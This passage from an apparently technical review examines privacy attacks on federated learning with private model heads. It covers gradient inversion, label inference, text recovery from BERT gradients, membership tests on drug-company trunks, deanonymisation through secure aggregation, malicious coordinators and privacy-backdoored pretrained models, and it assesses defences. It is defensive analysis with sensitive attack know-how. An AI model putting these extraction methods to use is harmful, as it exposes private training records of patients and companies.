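When Huang and colleagues withheld the labels from the attacker, the reconstructions of 16 small photographs became visibly worse. An attacker without the normalisation statistics could estimate them during the search and still recover the small photographs with some details missing, but could not produce a recognisable image of a single large photograph. A secret head hides the labels, so the first result should partly apply. It also hides the head's weights, but Huang and colleagues did not test the effect of hiding those. The normalisation statistics belong to the trunk, so a secret head does not hide them. A party has to keep them private separately, as in FedBN.

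In FedPer, the classifier never leaves the party. Yang and colleagues nevertheless write that "uploading a personalized classifier in FedPer" causes more leakage than ordinary federated averaging, in which parties share the whole network. They reached this conclusion by attacking several methods and measuring how closely the reconstructed images matched the originals.

Yang and colleagues' traffic figures agree with the usual definition of FedPer, in which the classifier is not sent. They report that FedPer needed 103 rounds and 85.6 MB to reach a target accuracy on one dataset. Their trunk takes up 415.6 KB, and 103 × 2 × 415.6 KB is 85.6 MB, so the total does not include a classifier. Either the attack used gradients that FedPer would not have sent, or the explanation for the result is wrong. Their own method, which they present as more private, uploads a classifier.

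The comparison reports only average image quality. It omits the batch size, the number of images, and whether the attacker knew the heads. FedPer also learned more slowly than ordinary averaging, which reached the same accuracy in 57 rounds. Networks are often easier to attack early in training, so the ranking might reflect training progress. The result is not good evidence that private heads increase or reduce leakage.

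### How well do the attacks work on real training?

Guo and colleagues tested the main types of attack under more realistic conditions. For the search-based attack, they used Geiping and colleagues' method on 64 images from each dataset and assumed that the attacker knew the labels. Reconstruction worsened with larger batches, larger images, deeper networks and further training. The attack did worse on a single image with a 50-layer network than on a batch of 64 with an 18-layer network.

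They also derive a bound on the reconstruction error. Part of it shrinks as the search continues, and the rest grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{B \times C \times H \times W},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $C$ the number of colour channels, and $H$ and $W$ the image's height and width. Increasing the batch from 1 to 64 makes this part 8 times as large. Enlarging the images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels makes it 7 times as large. The proof assumes that the search has a single, well-curved minimum, which neural networks do not generally provide, but the experiments show the same trend.

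Recovery was harder still when images in a batch shared a label. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four small photographs and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the match is closer. The ratio was 22.0 decibels with four different labels and 14.0 with four identical ones, so identical labels gave roughly six times the squared error. Images with the same label produce similar gradients, which makes them hard for the attacker to separate.

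Local training gave a good deal of protection. The table shows results for small photographs when parties trained for one to five epochs before sending an update.

| What the attacker knew about local training | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) |
|---|---|
| All the settings, so it could simulate every step | 11.5 to 15.2 |
| Nothing exact, so it simulated training with different settings | 10.9 to 13.7 |
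| Nothing, so it treated the update as one gradient | 10.5 to 11.6 |

Guo and colleagues consider even the best of these reconstructions unsatisfactory. An exact simulation would also require the party's head, which changes during local training, so an attacker who lacks it should do no better than the result in the first row, and probably worse. This gives FedPer and FedRep, in which parties train for whole epochs, an advantage over schemes that send a gradient after every batch.

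Other attacks use a generator, a network that produces realistic images. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradients with random noise, one variant still produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object, as long as it was given the labels. Those pictures came from the labels and the generator's training, so a realistic reconstruction does not prove that the gradient leaked anything. When the target images were unlike the generator's training images, the results did not show the right kind of object.

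A third approach is to train a network that turns gradients directly into records. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this for images and text in *Learning to Invert*, using auxiliary data to produce example pairs of records and gradients. Guo and colleagues doubt that an attacker would have suitable data, because the data must resemble the victim's. A coordinator may have none, but a competitor that takes part in joint training has records of the same type and could use its own head in place of the secret one.

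Guo and colleagues also attacked low-rank adapters on a frozen public model. They could reconstruct small images from the adapter gradients but not large ones, and smaller public models leaked less. Their attacker saw the gradients of both adapter matrices. If parties share only $A$ and keep $B$ private, as in FedSA-LoRA, the gradient of $A$ for one input vector is $(B^\top \delta)\,x^\top$. Each row of this gradient is the layer's input multiplied by an unknown number, as in a fully connected layer without biases. Keeping $B$ private therefore does not hide the input's direction, except at the start of training, when $B$ and the gradient are both zero. A sentence or an image gives the layer many input vectors, and their contributions to the gradient add up, as they do in a batch.

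Most of these experiments used images and convolutional networks, so they are little evidence of safety for parties whose data consists of tables, measurements or fingerprints. Such records often go directly into a fully connected layer, which is the easiest case for the attacker.

### What the update reveals about labels

When the parties share the whole network, the last layer gives away the label of a single record. Suppose the network assigns probabilities $p_c$ to the classes and uses the standard loss for classification, cross-entropy. The gradient with respect to the output for class $c$ is

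$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c ,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the third class is correct, the gradients are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9. Only the true class has a negative sign. An attacker can read the signs from the bias gradients, or from the weight gradients if the layer's inputs are never negative.

Zhao and colleagues introduced this trick in 2020 as iDLG, an improvement on the attack by Zhu and colleagues. The attacker determines the label first, then searches only for the image. Later work extended iDLG to batches, but Huang and colleagues point out that these methods cannot determine how many records share a label, or which ones they are.

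A private head removes this clue, because the party does not send the last layer's gradient. It does not remove all information about labels. The following is a derivation for a linear head, not the result of a tested attack. Let $v_t$ be the head's weight vector for task $t$ and $e_t$ the record's error on that task, with $e_t = 0$ for tasks on which the record has no label. The signal that the head passes back to the trunk is

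$$g = \sum_t e_t \, v_t .$$

Every record's $g$ is a combination of the same few vectors. If a record has a label for only one task, as many drug molecules do, $g$ points along that task's weight vector or in the opposite direction.

For a yes-or-no task, the error is the predicted probability minus the label, so it is negative for every active molecule and positive for every inactive one. In the next table, the head's weight vectors are (1, 2) for the first task and (3, −1) for the second. The attacker sees only the last column.

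| Molecule | Task | Predicted probability | True label | Signal $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | Active | (−0.9, −1.8) |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | Inactive | (0.2, 0.4) |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | Active | (−0.5, −1.0) |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | Inactive | (0.9, −0.3) |

The signals of A, B and C lie on one line, so the attacker can conclude that these molecules belong to the same task. The signals of A and C point in the same direction, opposite to B's, so A and C have the same label. D belongs to another task. With enough molecules, the attacker could also count the distinct lines to estimate how many tasks the party has.

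The attacker still cannot tell which group is active, because the updates would be identical if the party reversed the sign of the head and swapped the two labels. One molecule with a known result would resolve this, and a competitor may well have one, for instance from a publication. Guessing that the smaller group is active could also work, since active molecules are usually the minority.

The derivation depends on several conditions:

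- The attacker must obtain $g$ for individual records. It can do so if each update comes from one record and the trunk ends in a fully connected layer with biases. From a batch it gets only a mixture.
- The last trunk layer must not hide too much of the signal. With ReLU, inactive units report zero, so the attacker can compare two records only on units that both activate.
- The head must stay nearly the same between the updates that the attacker compares.
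- The head must be linear. In a deeper head, the direction of $g$ also depends on the record.

When a task has more than two classes, grouping works best early in training. An untrained head gives all classes similar probabilities, so records with the same label have similar errors. Later, the errors also depend on how the network divides probability among the wrong classes.

FedBABU gives labels less protection than this, because the coordinator knows every $v_t$ of the frozen head. If the head has no more classes than the trunk has outputs, the coordinator can normally solve the equation above for the errors and look for the negative one. A party that wants to hide its labels during joint training needs to keep its head secret from the coordinator.

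### Recovering text

An attacker has an additional advantage with text, because the words come from a known vocabulary. A language model begins with an embedding table that holds one row of numbers for each token. Zhu and colleagues note that only the rows for words in the training batch receive a gradient. If the table is part of the trunk, its update shows which words a party used, regardless of what the head does.

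The words alone do not give their order. To recover whole sentences, Zhu and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They searched for embeddings that produced gradients matching the real gradients, then replaced each embedding with the nearest entry in the embedding table. Starting from random tokens, the attack recovered the main content of three sentences from a conference website, with only a few mismatches. It used the gradients of the whole model, including the part that predicts the masked words.

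An attacker may be able to recover the word order of a single text without a search. BERT adds a trainable position vector to each word's embedding, so a word that occurs once has the same gradient as its position. The attacker can order the words by matching identical rows in the gradients of the word and position tables. If a word occurs twice, its row equals the sum of two position rows. This works with any private head, provided that the party trains and shares both tables. In a larger batch, the position rows add up over all the texts, and this simple matching fails.

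Freezing the tables does not fully prevent this leak. The gradient of a fully connected layer's weights lies in the space spanned by the layer's inputs. At the first such layer, an attacker can take each word in the vocabulary, compute the input it would produce at each position, and check whether that input lies in the space. The check works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs and the error signals do not duplicate each other. The attacker does not need to know the head, and has a limited list of candidates to test, unlike in an image search.

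### Which layers reveal the most?

Keeping the head private hides the gradients of the last layers, so it matters how much those gradients would have revealed. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (Mo, Borovykh and colleagues, 2021) measured leakage layer by layer in three image networks, each with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and in a similar network for text.

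Mo and colleagues measured leakage about inputs by repeating reconstruction attacks many times and counting how often the result was similar enough to the original image. The attacks produced nothing meaningful from the gradients of one layer alone, so the researchers used pairs of neighbouring layers. Leakage generally fell from the first pair to the last in the smallest network, but peaked in the middle in the two deeper ones. The last pair leaked least in every network.

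This result limits how much a private head can protect the inputs. The output layer's gradients leak least, so parties that keep only that layer private still share the gradients that leak most. However, Mo and colleagues' attacker knew all the weights, so the measurements show the effect of hiding the head's gradients, but not the effect of hiding its weights as well.

The pattern was different for attributes, such as a person's gender or race. To infer an attribute, the attacker trained a classifier on gradients from records with and without it. Leakage rose through the convolutional layers, peaked at the first fully connected layer and then fell. Mo and colleagues suggest that this layer combines general features, which also describe attributes the network was not trained to predict. Even 5% of the gradients revealed a lot about the attribute.

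Where the network is cut therefore determines whether this layer is shared or private. Each of the three image networks had three fully connected layers. If only the last is private, the layer that reveals the most about attributes stays in the trunk. Making all three private would withhold that layer's gradients, but a larger private head can reduce accuracy when parties have few records.

Mixing other records into an update reduced leakage of both inputs and attributes. Inputs became very difficult to reconstruct when the update contained about ten times as much other data as target data, and attributes became hard to infer at 30 to 50 times as much. Leakage also fell during roughly the first 10 epochs of training for inputs and 20 for attributes, then barely changed up to epoch 100. Guo and colleagues found a clearer difference between untrained and well-trained networks, but both studies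 indicate that updates from the earliest rounds leak the most.

Rasul, Alqobaisi and colleagues (2025), in *Images in Motion?*, tested the effect of keeping the input layers out of the shared part, using surveillance video. In one arrangement, a fixed pretrained network turned the frames into features, and the parties shared only the gradients of a classifier trained on those features. Frames were much harder to reconstruct than when the shared network received them directly, although some leakage remained possible if the classifier was too simple.

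The ratio formula explains both findings. If the shared classifier begins with a fully connected layer, a single-record update can reveal the features exactly, but the attacker must still reconstruct the picture from them. The attacker can test candidate pictures if the feature extractor is public, but not if the input layers are private, as in LG-FedAvg. Private input layers still leave the output layer shared, so the sign of the output layer's gradient again reveals the label.

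## Can others tell that a record was used, and by whom?

A party can sometimes tell that someone else trained on a particular record, even when a cryptographic protocol hides every party's separate update. Linking the record to its owner is harder, but it becomes possible when a party leaves during training, and sometimes when parties take several local steps between messages.

### How secure aggregation works

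In secure aggregation, each pair of parties agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel and the coordinator learns only the sum. The parties calculate modulo a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.

In the next table, three parties each have one trunk gradient, rounded to a whole number, and calculate modulo 100.

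| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True update | 5 | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +37 | −37 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +12 | | −12 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +61 | −61 | 0 |
| Message, modulo 100 | 54 | 22 | 31 | 7 |

The coordinator adds 54, 22 and 31 to get 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The coordinator cannot recover A's update from 54, because every possible update would give 54 with some choice of masks. In practice, each pair of parties shares a secret seed, which both use to generate fresh masks for every trunk weight in every round.

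A party learns slightly more than the coordinator because it knows its own update. Party A can subtract its 5 from the sum and learn that B and C together contributed 2. With only two parties, each would learn the other's update exactly.

The MELLODDY companies also wanted to hide the sum from the coordinator. Oldenhof and colleagues describe an additional mask known to all the companies but not to the coordinator. If this mask is 20 in the example, the messages become 74, 42 and 51, and the coordinator calculates a sum of 67. The companies subtract the mask three times to get 7. Only the companies can then see the trunk and its summed gradients.

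A second change shortened the messages. Many of the trunk gradients in a batch are zero, but a company cannot leave out its zeros, because the masks for a weight cancel only if every company sends a value for it, and no company knows where the others have zeros. In each round, the companies therefore used a common seed to choose the same random subset of weights. They sent masked gradients for that subset and left the other weights unchanged.

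MELLODDY also dropped the part of the standard protocol that lets the remaining parties remove a disconnected party's masks. Without it, the round fails if anyone is missing. If C disconnects in the example, the messages from A and B add up to 76, which does not reveal their true sum of 3.

### Testing for a known molecule

These protections leave another participating company as the main observer. Pejo and colleagues tested what such a company could learn by dividing public ChEMBL data among ten simulated companies, each with 256 to 68,359 samples and 2 to 340 tasks. The trunk had 32,000 inputs but only 40 units.

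They tried two membership tests. In both, the attacker already has a molecule in mind and wants to know whether anyone trained on it.

The first test uses the outputs of a finished trunk. The attacker trains its own copy of the model on data similar to the companies' data. It then records the copy's 40 trunk outputs for molecules that the copy was and was not trained on, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups. It then applies the classifier to the real trunk's outputs. The test was 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

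The second test uses the summed trunk gradients from one round and needs no attack model, labels or knowledge of the heads. As described in the previous section, a molecule adds nothing to the gradient of any weight attached to a position where its fingerprint is zero. An average ChEMBL fingerprint has fewer than 70 non-zero entries among its 32,000 positions, so a small batch leaves the gradients at many positions at zero.

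Suppose the attacker's molecule has ones at positions 3, 8 and 12. If every gradient attached to position 8 is zero, the molecule was almost certainly not in the batch. If all three positions have non-zero gradients, it may have been. Pejo and colleagues count a position as used when more than half of its gradients are non-zero, and report a match when all the molecule's positions are used.

This test still works when the companies' gradients are added together, because a position that no company used has a sum of zero and secure aggregation gives the exact sum.

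The test's errors are false alarms. One molecule in the batch might use positions 3 and 8 and another might use position 12, so that together they look like the attacker's molecule. Pejo and colleagues ran the test on 200 molecules, each with 50 batches that contained the molecule and 50 that did not. The test detected the molecule every time it was present and was 82% accurate overall.

### What a positive result means

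Half the batches in this experiment contained the molecule, but a company that checks a long list of molecules against a competitor's data would find far fewer matches. The table shows how much this difference matters. The false-alarm rates and the last column are calculated from the published results.

| | Trunk outputs | Summed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 82% |
| Present molecules that the test flags | 68% | 100% |
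| Absent molecules that the test flags | 44% | 35% |
| Correct alarms when half the molecules are present | 61% | 74% |
| Correct alarms when one in 100 is present | 1.5% | 2.8% |

For example, suppose an attacker applies the gradient test to 10,000 molecules, and 100 of them are in the batch. The test flags all 100, but it also flags about 3,465 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 3% of the flagged molecules are in the batch, so one positive result is very weak evidence that a company holds the molecule. A negative result is much more informative, because the test missed no molecule in the experiment.

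Repeating the test can help rule out absent molecules. If the 100 molecules are in every batch that the attacker checks, and false alarms are independent, about 52 absent molecules would pass five tests in a row, and fewer than one would pass ten.

Ordinary training makes the attack harder, because a molecule is in only one batch per pass through the data. In a pass of 50 batches, a molecule in the data would trigger about 18.2 alarms and one not in the data about 17.5. Over 20 passes, the difference comes to 13 alarms, which is less than the normal random variation of about 15. An attacker would also need to know how many alarms to expect for that molecule, since common fragments cause more alarms than rare ones.

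The test would probably have been much less useful on MELLODDY's very large batches, because many more fingerprint positions would have had non-zero gradients, causing more false alarms. Pejo and colleagues found that larger batches make the test less accurate, and they warn that results on companies' private data may differ. Their 82% is therefore better evidence about small companies that train on small batches than about MELLODDY.

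Oldenhof and colleagues cite the same audit for a higher figure. They give an accuracy "above 90%" for a test on one company's separate update. The audit's June 2022 version reports no such test. The only overall success figure it gives above 90% is the estimated chance that at least one of the two tests succeeds:

$$1 - (1 - 0.82)(1 - 0.6) \approx 0.93 .$$

The figure may come from this calculation, but the calculation does not give an accuracy, because it treats the two tests as independent and ignores false alarms. The same formula would give two coin tosses a 75% chance of success. A test on a single company's update might well be more accurate than one on the sum, because fewer molecules could cause false alarms, but the audit did not measure this.

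### When a party leaves

Secure aggregation hides which company contributed a molecule as long as the same companies take part in every round. If one company leaves, an attacker can compare membership test results from before and after its departure. A molecule detected only in the earlier results probably belonged to that company. Pejo and colleagues call this an N − 1 attack.

In a simulation, all the companies trained together for 30 epochs, then one was removed and the rest continued for another 30. The attacker tested for a molecule that belonged to the removed company and got a positive result in 26 of the first 30 epochs and in none of the last 30.

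To see how unlikely this would be by chance, imagine that the 26 positive epochs had fallen at random among the 60. The probability that all of them would fall in the first half is

$$\frac{\binom{30}{26}}{\binom{60}{26}} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-13} .$$

Even an attacker who tried a million molecules would be very unlikely to see such a pattern by accident.

But the molecule was probably an easy target. With a false-alarm rate of 35% per batch, an attacker who checked even one batch per epoch would get 30 negatives in a row only about twice in a million attempts. The result shows that attribution can work but doesn't give a success rate for typical molecules. A molecule held by a company that stayed would have been a useful control, because its results should not have changed.

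The attack fails if another company also holds the molecule, because the positive results then continue. The attack works in reverse when a company joins. An attacker can also make a before-and-after comparison when a company's servers crash for a few rounds.

Changes in participation can reveal more general facts about a party. In *Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, a poster from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, a few simple scoring rules recovered the ranking of participants by data quality. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that this method only works when the group of participants changes, so it does not apply to MELLODDY.

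### Regrouping recovered records

An attacker can sometimes tell which party a record came from even when nobody joins or leaves. In *SRATTA*, Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023) recovered records from the combined model alone and sorted them into groups that each came from one party. The attack does not reveal which party that is, but an attacker who knows who owns one record, perhaps from a publication, can attribute the rest of its group.

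SRATTA requires the following conditions:

- The model begins with a fully connected layer that has biases and uses ReLU.
- The attacker sees the combined model after every round.
- Parties take several local steps per round.
- No record occurs twice in the combined data.
- The attacker can recognise a valid record, for example because its entries must all be zeros and ones.

The attack has three steps:

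1. **Recover records.** For each first-layer unit, the attacker divides the change in the weights by the change in the bias, as in the previous section. If only one record activated the unit during the round, the result is that record. The attacker keeps only results that look like valid records.
2. **Explain the other units.** The attacker looks for a small number of recovered records whose weighted sum gives the change in a unit's weights and bias.
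3. **Group the records.** The attacker checks which of those records activated the unit at the start of the round. If only one did, all the records that contributed to the unit's change belong to the same party.

The third step works because all parties start the round with the same trunk. Suppose a unit has weights (1, −1) and a bias of 0. Party A holds the records (2, 1) and (1, 1.5). The first record gives the unit a value of 1, which activates it, while the second gives −0.5, which does not.

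A trains on the first record, which moves its copy of the weights to (1.4, −0.8) and the bias to 0.2. The second record now gives 0.4, so it activates the unit and contributes to the next local step. After the round, the attacker sees a change in the unit that mixes the two records.

If another party had held the second record, that party's copy of the unit would have stayed at (1, −1), and the record would have contributed nothing. Only another of that party's records could have moved that copy, and that record would also appear in the mixture, so the two records must belong to the same party. The attacker can then use known groups to sort more records. If all the records that activated a unit at the start belong to one party, so does every other record in that unit's mixture.

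Marchand and colleagues tested models that the parties shared completely, but private heads would probably not prevent the attack. The heads affect how much each record changes a first-layer unit, but the attacker does not need to know those amounts in advance.

In the main tests, five parties each held 100 records and took five local steps per round for 20 rounds. The attacker saw 20 training runs, as could happen when parties try out different settings. The table shows the results with and without a defence. The overall score combines the share of records recovered with the quality of the grouping, and a perfect attack would score 1.

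| Data | Records recovered | Overall score | Recovered when parties withhold units with one record | Recovered when parties withhold units with up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 58.5% | 0.49 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DNA sequences | 51.6% | 0.23 | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Pictures of clothing | 47.6% | 0.28 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Breast cancer patients | 27.9% | 0.19 | 5.1% | 0.0% |

The recovered records were exact copies, apart from rounding. Larger batches and more local steps weakened the attack, but it still recovered more than 10% of records with batches of 32 or with 20 local steps. It also worked when all the parties had similar data, a case in which clustering similar records alone failed.

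A party can defend itself by counting how many of its records activated each unit during the round, then resetting any unit with too few to its starting weights before sending the update. A threshold of one record was not always enough, because one record sometimes dominated a unit that several had activated. With a threshold of four, the attack recovered almost nothing.

This defence withheld between 4% and 26% of the units and barely changed the models' performance. The photograph model classified only about a quarter of pictures correctly with or without the defence, so its result is weak evidence that the defence would not harm a good model. Marchand and colleagues also warn that the defence has no formal proof of security and could suppress unusual records too often.

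Local training makes images harder to reconstruct, as the previous section described, but it also makes the grouping possible. If parties send an update after every batch, a record can contribute to a unit only if it activated the unit at the start, so the third step cannot work. MELLODDY sent updates this way, so SRATTA could not have grouped its molecules. FedPer and FedRep normally take many local steps and would be more exposed if their trunks began with a fully connected layer. SRATTA also assumes that records are unique, which would be false if companies held some of the same molecules.

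### How well can a sum hide one update?

Secure aggregation is sometimes described as if the other parties' updates acted like the random noise in differential privacy. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* by giving an honest-but-curious coordinator two possible updates from one party and the sum from a single round. The coordinator had to decide which of the two was in the sum.

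The more weights there are, the less the other parties' updates hide the answer. Suppose the two candidates differ at every weight by a fifth of the standard deviation of the other parties' sum. One weight then reveals very little. But if the variation is independent from weight to weight, 100 weights together separate the candidates by two standard deviations, and 10,000 weights by 20.

Ngo and colleagues make this precise for a sum that behaves like Gaussian noise. Let $d$ be the number of weights and $n$ the number of other parties. In the worst case, the separation between two possible updates, in standard deviations, is at least

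$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n} .$$

The coordinator would be wrong about 31% of the time at a separation of 1 and about 0.6% of the time at a separation of 5. For good protection, a model would need far fewer weights than there are parties, and neural networks almost never have so few.

The experiments used the first round of training, with 60 to 90 parties. Even for a model with only 210 weights, both kinds of error could be as low as 0.5% at the same time. Having 90 parties instead of 60 made little difference. The errors were lower still for a model with 7,850 weights. Splitting the model into small pieces and aggregating each piece separately would not prevent the attack, because the attacker can combine what it learns from each piece.

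The drug companies' typical trunk has 192 million weights, and each company's contribution is masked by those of only nine others. For these values, the formula gives a separation of more than 9,000. Nine companies are too few to rely on the Gaussian approximation, but the sum still almost certainly offers no formal guarantee.

A real attacker may fail even when the guarantee is weak. In this test, the coordinator had two complete candidate updates, the worst pair the researchers could find, and could simulate thousands of typical updates. A competitor trying to learn whether a rival used a certain molecule does not have the rival's head, so it cannot calculate the update the molecule would have produced. MELLODDY's coordinator could not have attempted such an attack because it never saw the sum.

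### Finished models and repeated observation

Someone who buys a finished trunk can't examine the summed gradients and must rely on tests such as the one on trunk outputs. A complete network, with its head, can reveal more. In *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025), Krüger, Östman and colleagues attacked networks that predict molecular properties, using only the networks' predictions. They found significant privacy risks for every dataset and type of network they tried, and combining several attacks increased the risk.

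Their study measured how many training molecules an attacker could identify without any false alarms. This is more useful here than average accuracy, because a test that is only slightly better than guessing overall could still identify a few molecules with near certainty, and those could be valuable. Molecules from the rarer class were particularly exposed. In drug discovery these are often the active ones, which companies most want to protect.

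These results apply directly to a company that publishes its trunk and head together. They do not show that a trunk alone is equally revealing, because the attacks used predictions, which a buyer cannot obtain without the head. Some of the datasets were also small, and networks tend to memorise small datasets more than large ones. The blood–brain barrier dataset, for example, had 859 training molecules.

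Krüger and colleagues found that representing molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds may reduce the risk, which could help the ADMET Network because its trunk uses such graphs. The gradient test by Pejo and colleagues also would not apply there directly, because it needs a fingerprint that goes straight into a fully connected layer.

A party that takes part in training sees many versions of the trunk as well as the final one. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) points out that changes in a shared model can reveal information about a party's data even to an observer who doesn't see each party's individual updates.

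*An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) turns these changes into a membership test. In each round, the attacker trains its own copy of the model on records it knows. For each record, it measures the size of the last layer's gradient in every round. It then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of records that the copy trained on from those of records that it did not, and applies the classifier to a new record's sequence.

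They found that more rounds can make members easier to identify, and that the coordinator is a greater threat than another party. Detailed data with many features leaked more than simple tables. They also explain why membership can matter so much in medicine. About 0.6% of people in Spain receive a cancer diagnosis in a year. If half the people in a medical dataset have cancer, learning that someone is in it raises the estimated probability that they have cancer from 0.6% to 50%.

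A private head would block this attack in its published form, because an attacker needs the head's weights to calculate the last layer's gradient. The attacker could try the same method on the trunk with a head of its own, but the published experiments do not test how well that would work.

### Fixed membership, groups and contracts

The designers of MELLODDY accepted that a company might learn that someone had used a molecule, and concentrated on preventing it from learning who. Pejo and colleagues recommend that the same companies take part in every round. MELLODDY's masks helped enforce this, because a round could not finish without every company. All messages had the same size and format, so traffic patterns did not distinguish one company from another either.

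If membership has to change, Oldenhof and colleagues suggest legally requiring companies to join or leave in groups. If three companies leave together, for example, a molecule that disappears with them could belong to any of the three. The researchers consider the remaining risks acceptable with this rule and secure aggregation in place.

Such rules can be more practical than noise because a small consortium usually has too few participants to offset the accuracy lost to differential privacy (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023). Protecting each party's whole dataset also requires more noise than protecting single records. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* describes whole-dataset protection as the typical goal in joint training, and Pejo and colleagues know of no other proven defence against the N − 1 attack.

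Rules about membership may not be enough to hide who owns a molecule. In a group of ten companies, a member trying to identify the owner has only nine candidates. If the molecule resembles compounds in a company's patents, or acts on a protein that only two of them study, the attacker may be able to guess the owner without a change in membership. Fixed membership also doesn't protect against SRATTA, which already assumes that all parties take part in every round.

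If a company joins between training runs, a competitor can also compare membership tests from the old and new runs, which could help show whether the new company supplied a record. This comparison would be less reliable than one within a single run, because training starts again and the other companies may have added data. The ADMET Network, which has two companies joining its original five, would face this risk if it retrained its trunk with the new members.

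Contracts can forbid members from running these tests, but a breach would be hard to detect. An honest-but-curious company receives the summed gradients legitimately and can store them and analyse them later on its own computers without sending any unusual messages.

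## What if the coordinator or a party cheats?

A coordinator that alters the trunk can recover individual records even from very large batches, and a private head does little to stop it. It can also defeat secure aggregation by sending different trunks to different parties, unless the parties check that they all hold the same trunk. A dishonest party can use its updates to plant a hidden behaviour in the trunk. Private heads resist simple versions of this attack, but researchers have since designed attacks for personalised models.

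### A trunk designed to leak

Large batches normally mix the gradients of many records, but whoever supplies the trunk can choose weights that keep the records apart. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this by adding a layer whose units all measure the same property of a record, such as an image's average brightness, but respond above different thresholds.

Suppose a batch contains three images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and that one unit responds to brightness above 0.4 and a second to brightness above 0.6. The 0.5 and 0.7 images activate the first unit, but only the 0.7 image activates the second. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's leaves only the 0.5 image's contribution, and dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives an exact copy of that image.

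Fowl and colleagues placed 128 such units in front of an 18-layer image network and attacked a batch of 64 photographs. They recovered most of the photographs almost perfectly, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 75.75 decibels. An earlier search-based attack had averaged 12.93 decibels on batches of only eight.

Even larger batches do not help if the coordinator is content with one record. If a fraction $q$ of all records falls within some narrow range of brightness, the chance that exactly one record in a batch of $n$ does so is

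$$n\,q\,(1-q)^{n-1}.$$

This probability is highest when $q = 1/n$, where it is about 37% for any large $n$. Fowl and colleagues give a more cautious figure of one record in every four batches. In one test they extracted a single photograph, exact to machine precision, from a batch of 16,384. The attack works the same way whether the batch comes from one party or many, so secure aggregation hides only which party the record came from.

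As with honest-but-curious attackers, the private head does not affect the division. But it can interfere with the subtraction, which works only if each record produces the same error signal at both units. The coordinator can arrange this when the next layer belongs to the trunk. In a one-layer trunk like the drug companies', the next layer is the private head, whose weights differ from unit to unit, so the subtraction would leave a mixture of records. A unit that responds only to rare records needs no subtraction, however, so the head offers no protection there as long as it passes back some error.

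The coordinator needs to know roughly how the measured property varies among the parties' records. An extra layer at the start of an image network might look suspicious, but networks for tables or fingerprints often begin with a fully connected layer, so there the coordinator would have to change only the weights, and could do so for a single round. Local training shifts the thresholds, but with a modified design, about 70% of 64 images were still identifiable after eight local steps.

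### Corrupted pretrained models

Parties often start from a public pretrained model, whose supplier may take no part in the training. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that such a supplier can collect training records without seeing any updates. The supplier alters the model once, before the victim downloads it, and later inspects the finished weights. The victim adds a new output layer with random weights and trains the whole network, so the supplier has no control over the head.

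Later training would normally overwrite a record the attacker had captured. To prevent this, Feng and Tramèr designed single-use units. When a record activates one, the resulting update writes the record into the unit's weights and switches the unit off for the rest of training.

The random head makes the unit push the prediction strongly towards an arbitrary class, and the unit switches off if that class is wrong. With $C$ classes, this happens with probability $1 - 1/C$, which is 98% for 50 classes but 50% for two. A hospital whose head distinguishes only sick from healthy patients would therefore be a harder target than one whose head distinguishes many diseases.

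Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from image and text transformers. The images were recognisable but in greyscale, and some sentences were nearly perfect. The corrupted models still reached 83% accuracy on a set of object photographs and 78% on a set of questions, somewhat less than they would have without the corruption. Units that failed to switch off could ruin the model, so Feng and Tramèr used fewer of these units than there were classes and reported only runs in which the model stayed useful.

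The captured records are in the trunk's weights, so a buyer who had also supplied the starting model could read them without the head. However, Feng and Tramèr tested the attack on one victim at a time. In joint training, averaging would shrink the change that switches a unit off, so the attack might fail more often.

Another version of the attack works when the attacker can only query the finished model. The supplier prepares the model for one particular record and can then determine with 100% accuracy whether the victim trained on that record. Someone who buys only the trunk could not use this version directly, because it needs the victim's predictions.

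### Attacks on adapters

Sharing only small adapters on a frozen public model gives an attacker far fewer gradients to work with. An adapter typically has 1 to 64 units in its narrow middle layer, compared with 3,072 in the corresponding layer of a common image transformer. In *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Sami, Sen and colleagues (2025) overcame this limit with an attack called PEFTLeak. The coordinator alters the frozen model so that pieces of each image reach the adapters almost unchanged, and sets different adapters to capture different pieces. If the adapters are too small to capture everything, the coordinator can repeat the attack over several rounds.

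Sami and colleagues report accurate recovery of large batches from three sets of small images. A later comparison in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) is less favourable to their attack, PEFTLeak. On one of the same datasets, PEFTLeak reached 16.25 decibels for single images and 15.57 for batches of four, compared with 25.91 and 20.97 for the paper's own attack, which does not rely on malicious weights. PEFTLeak did slightly better on larger batches, but parties could detect it because it harms the model's performance.

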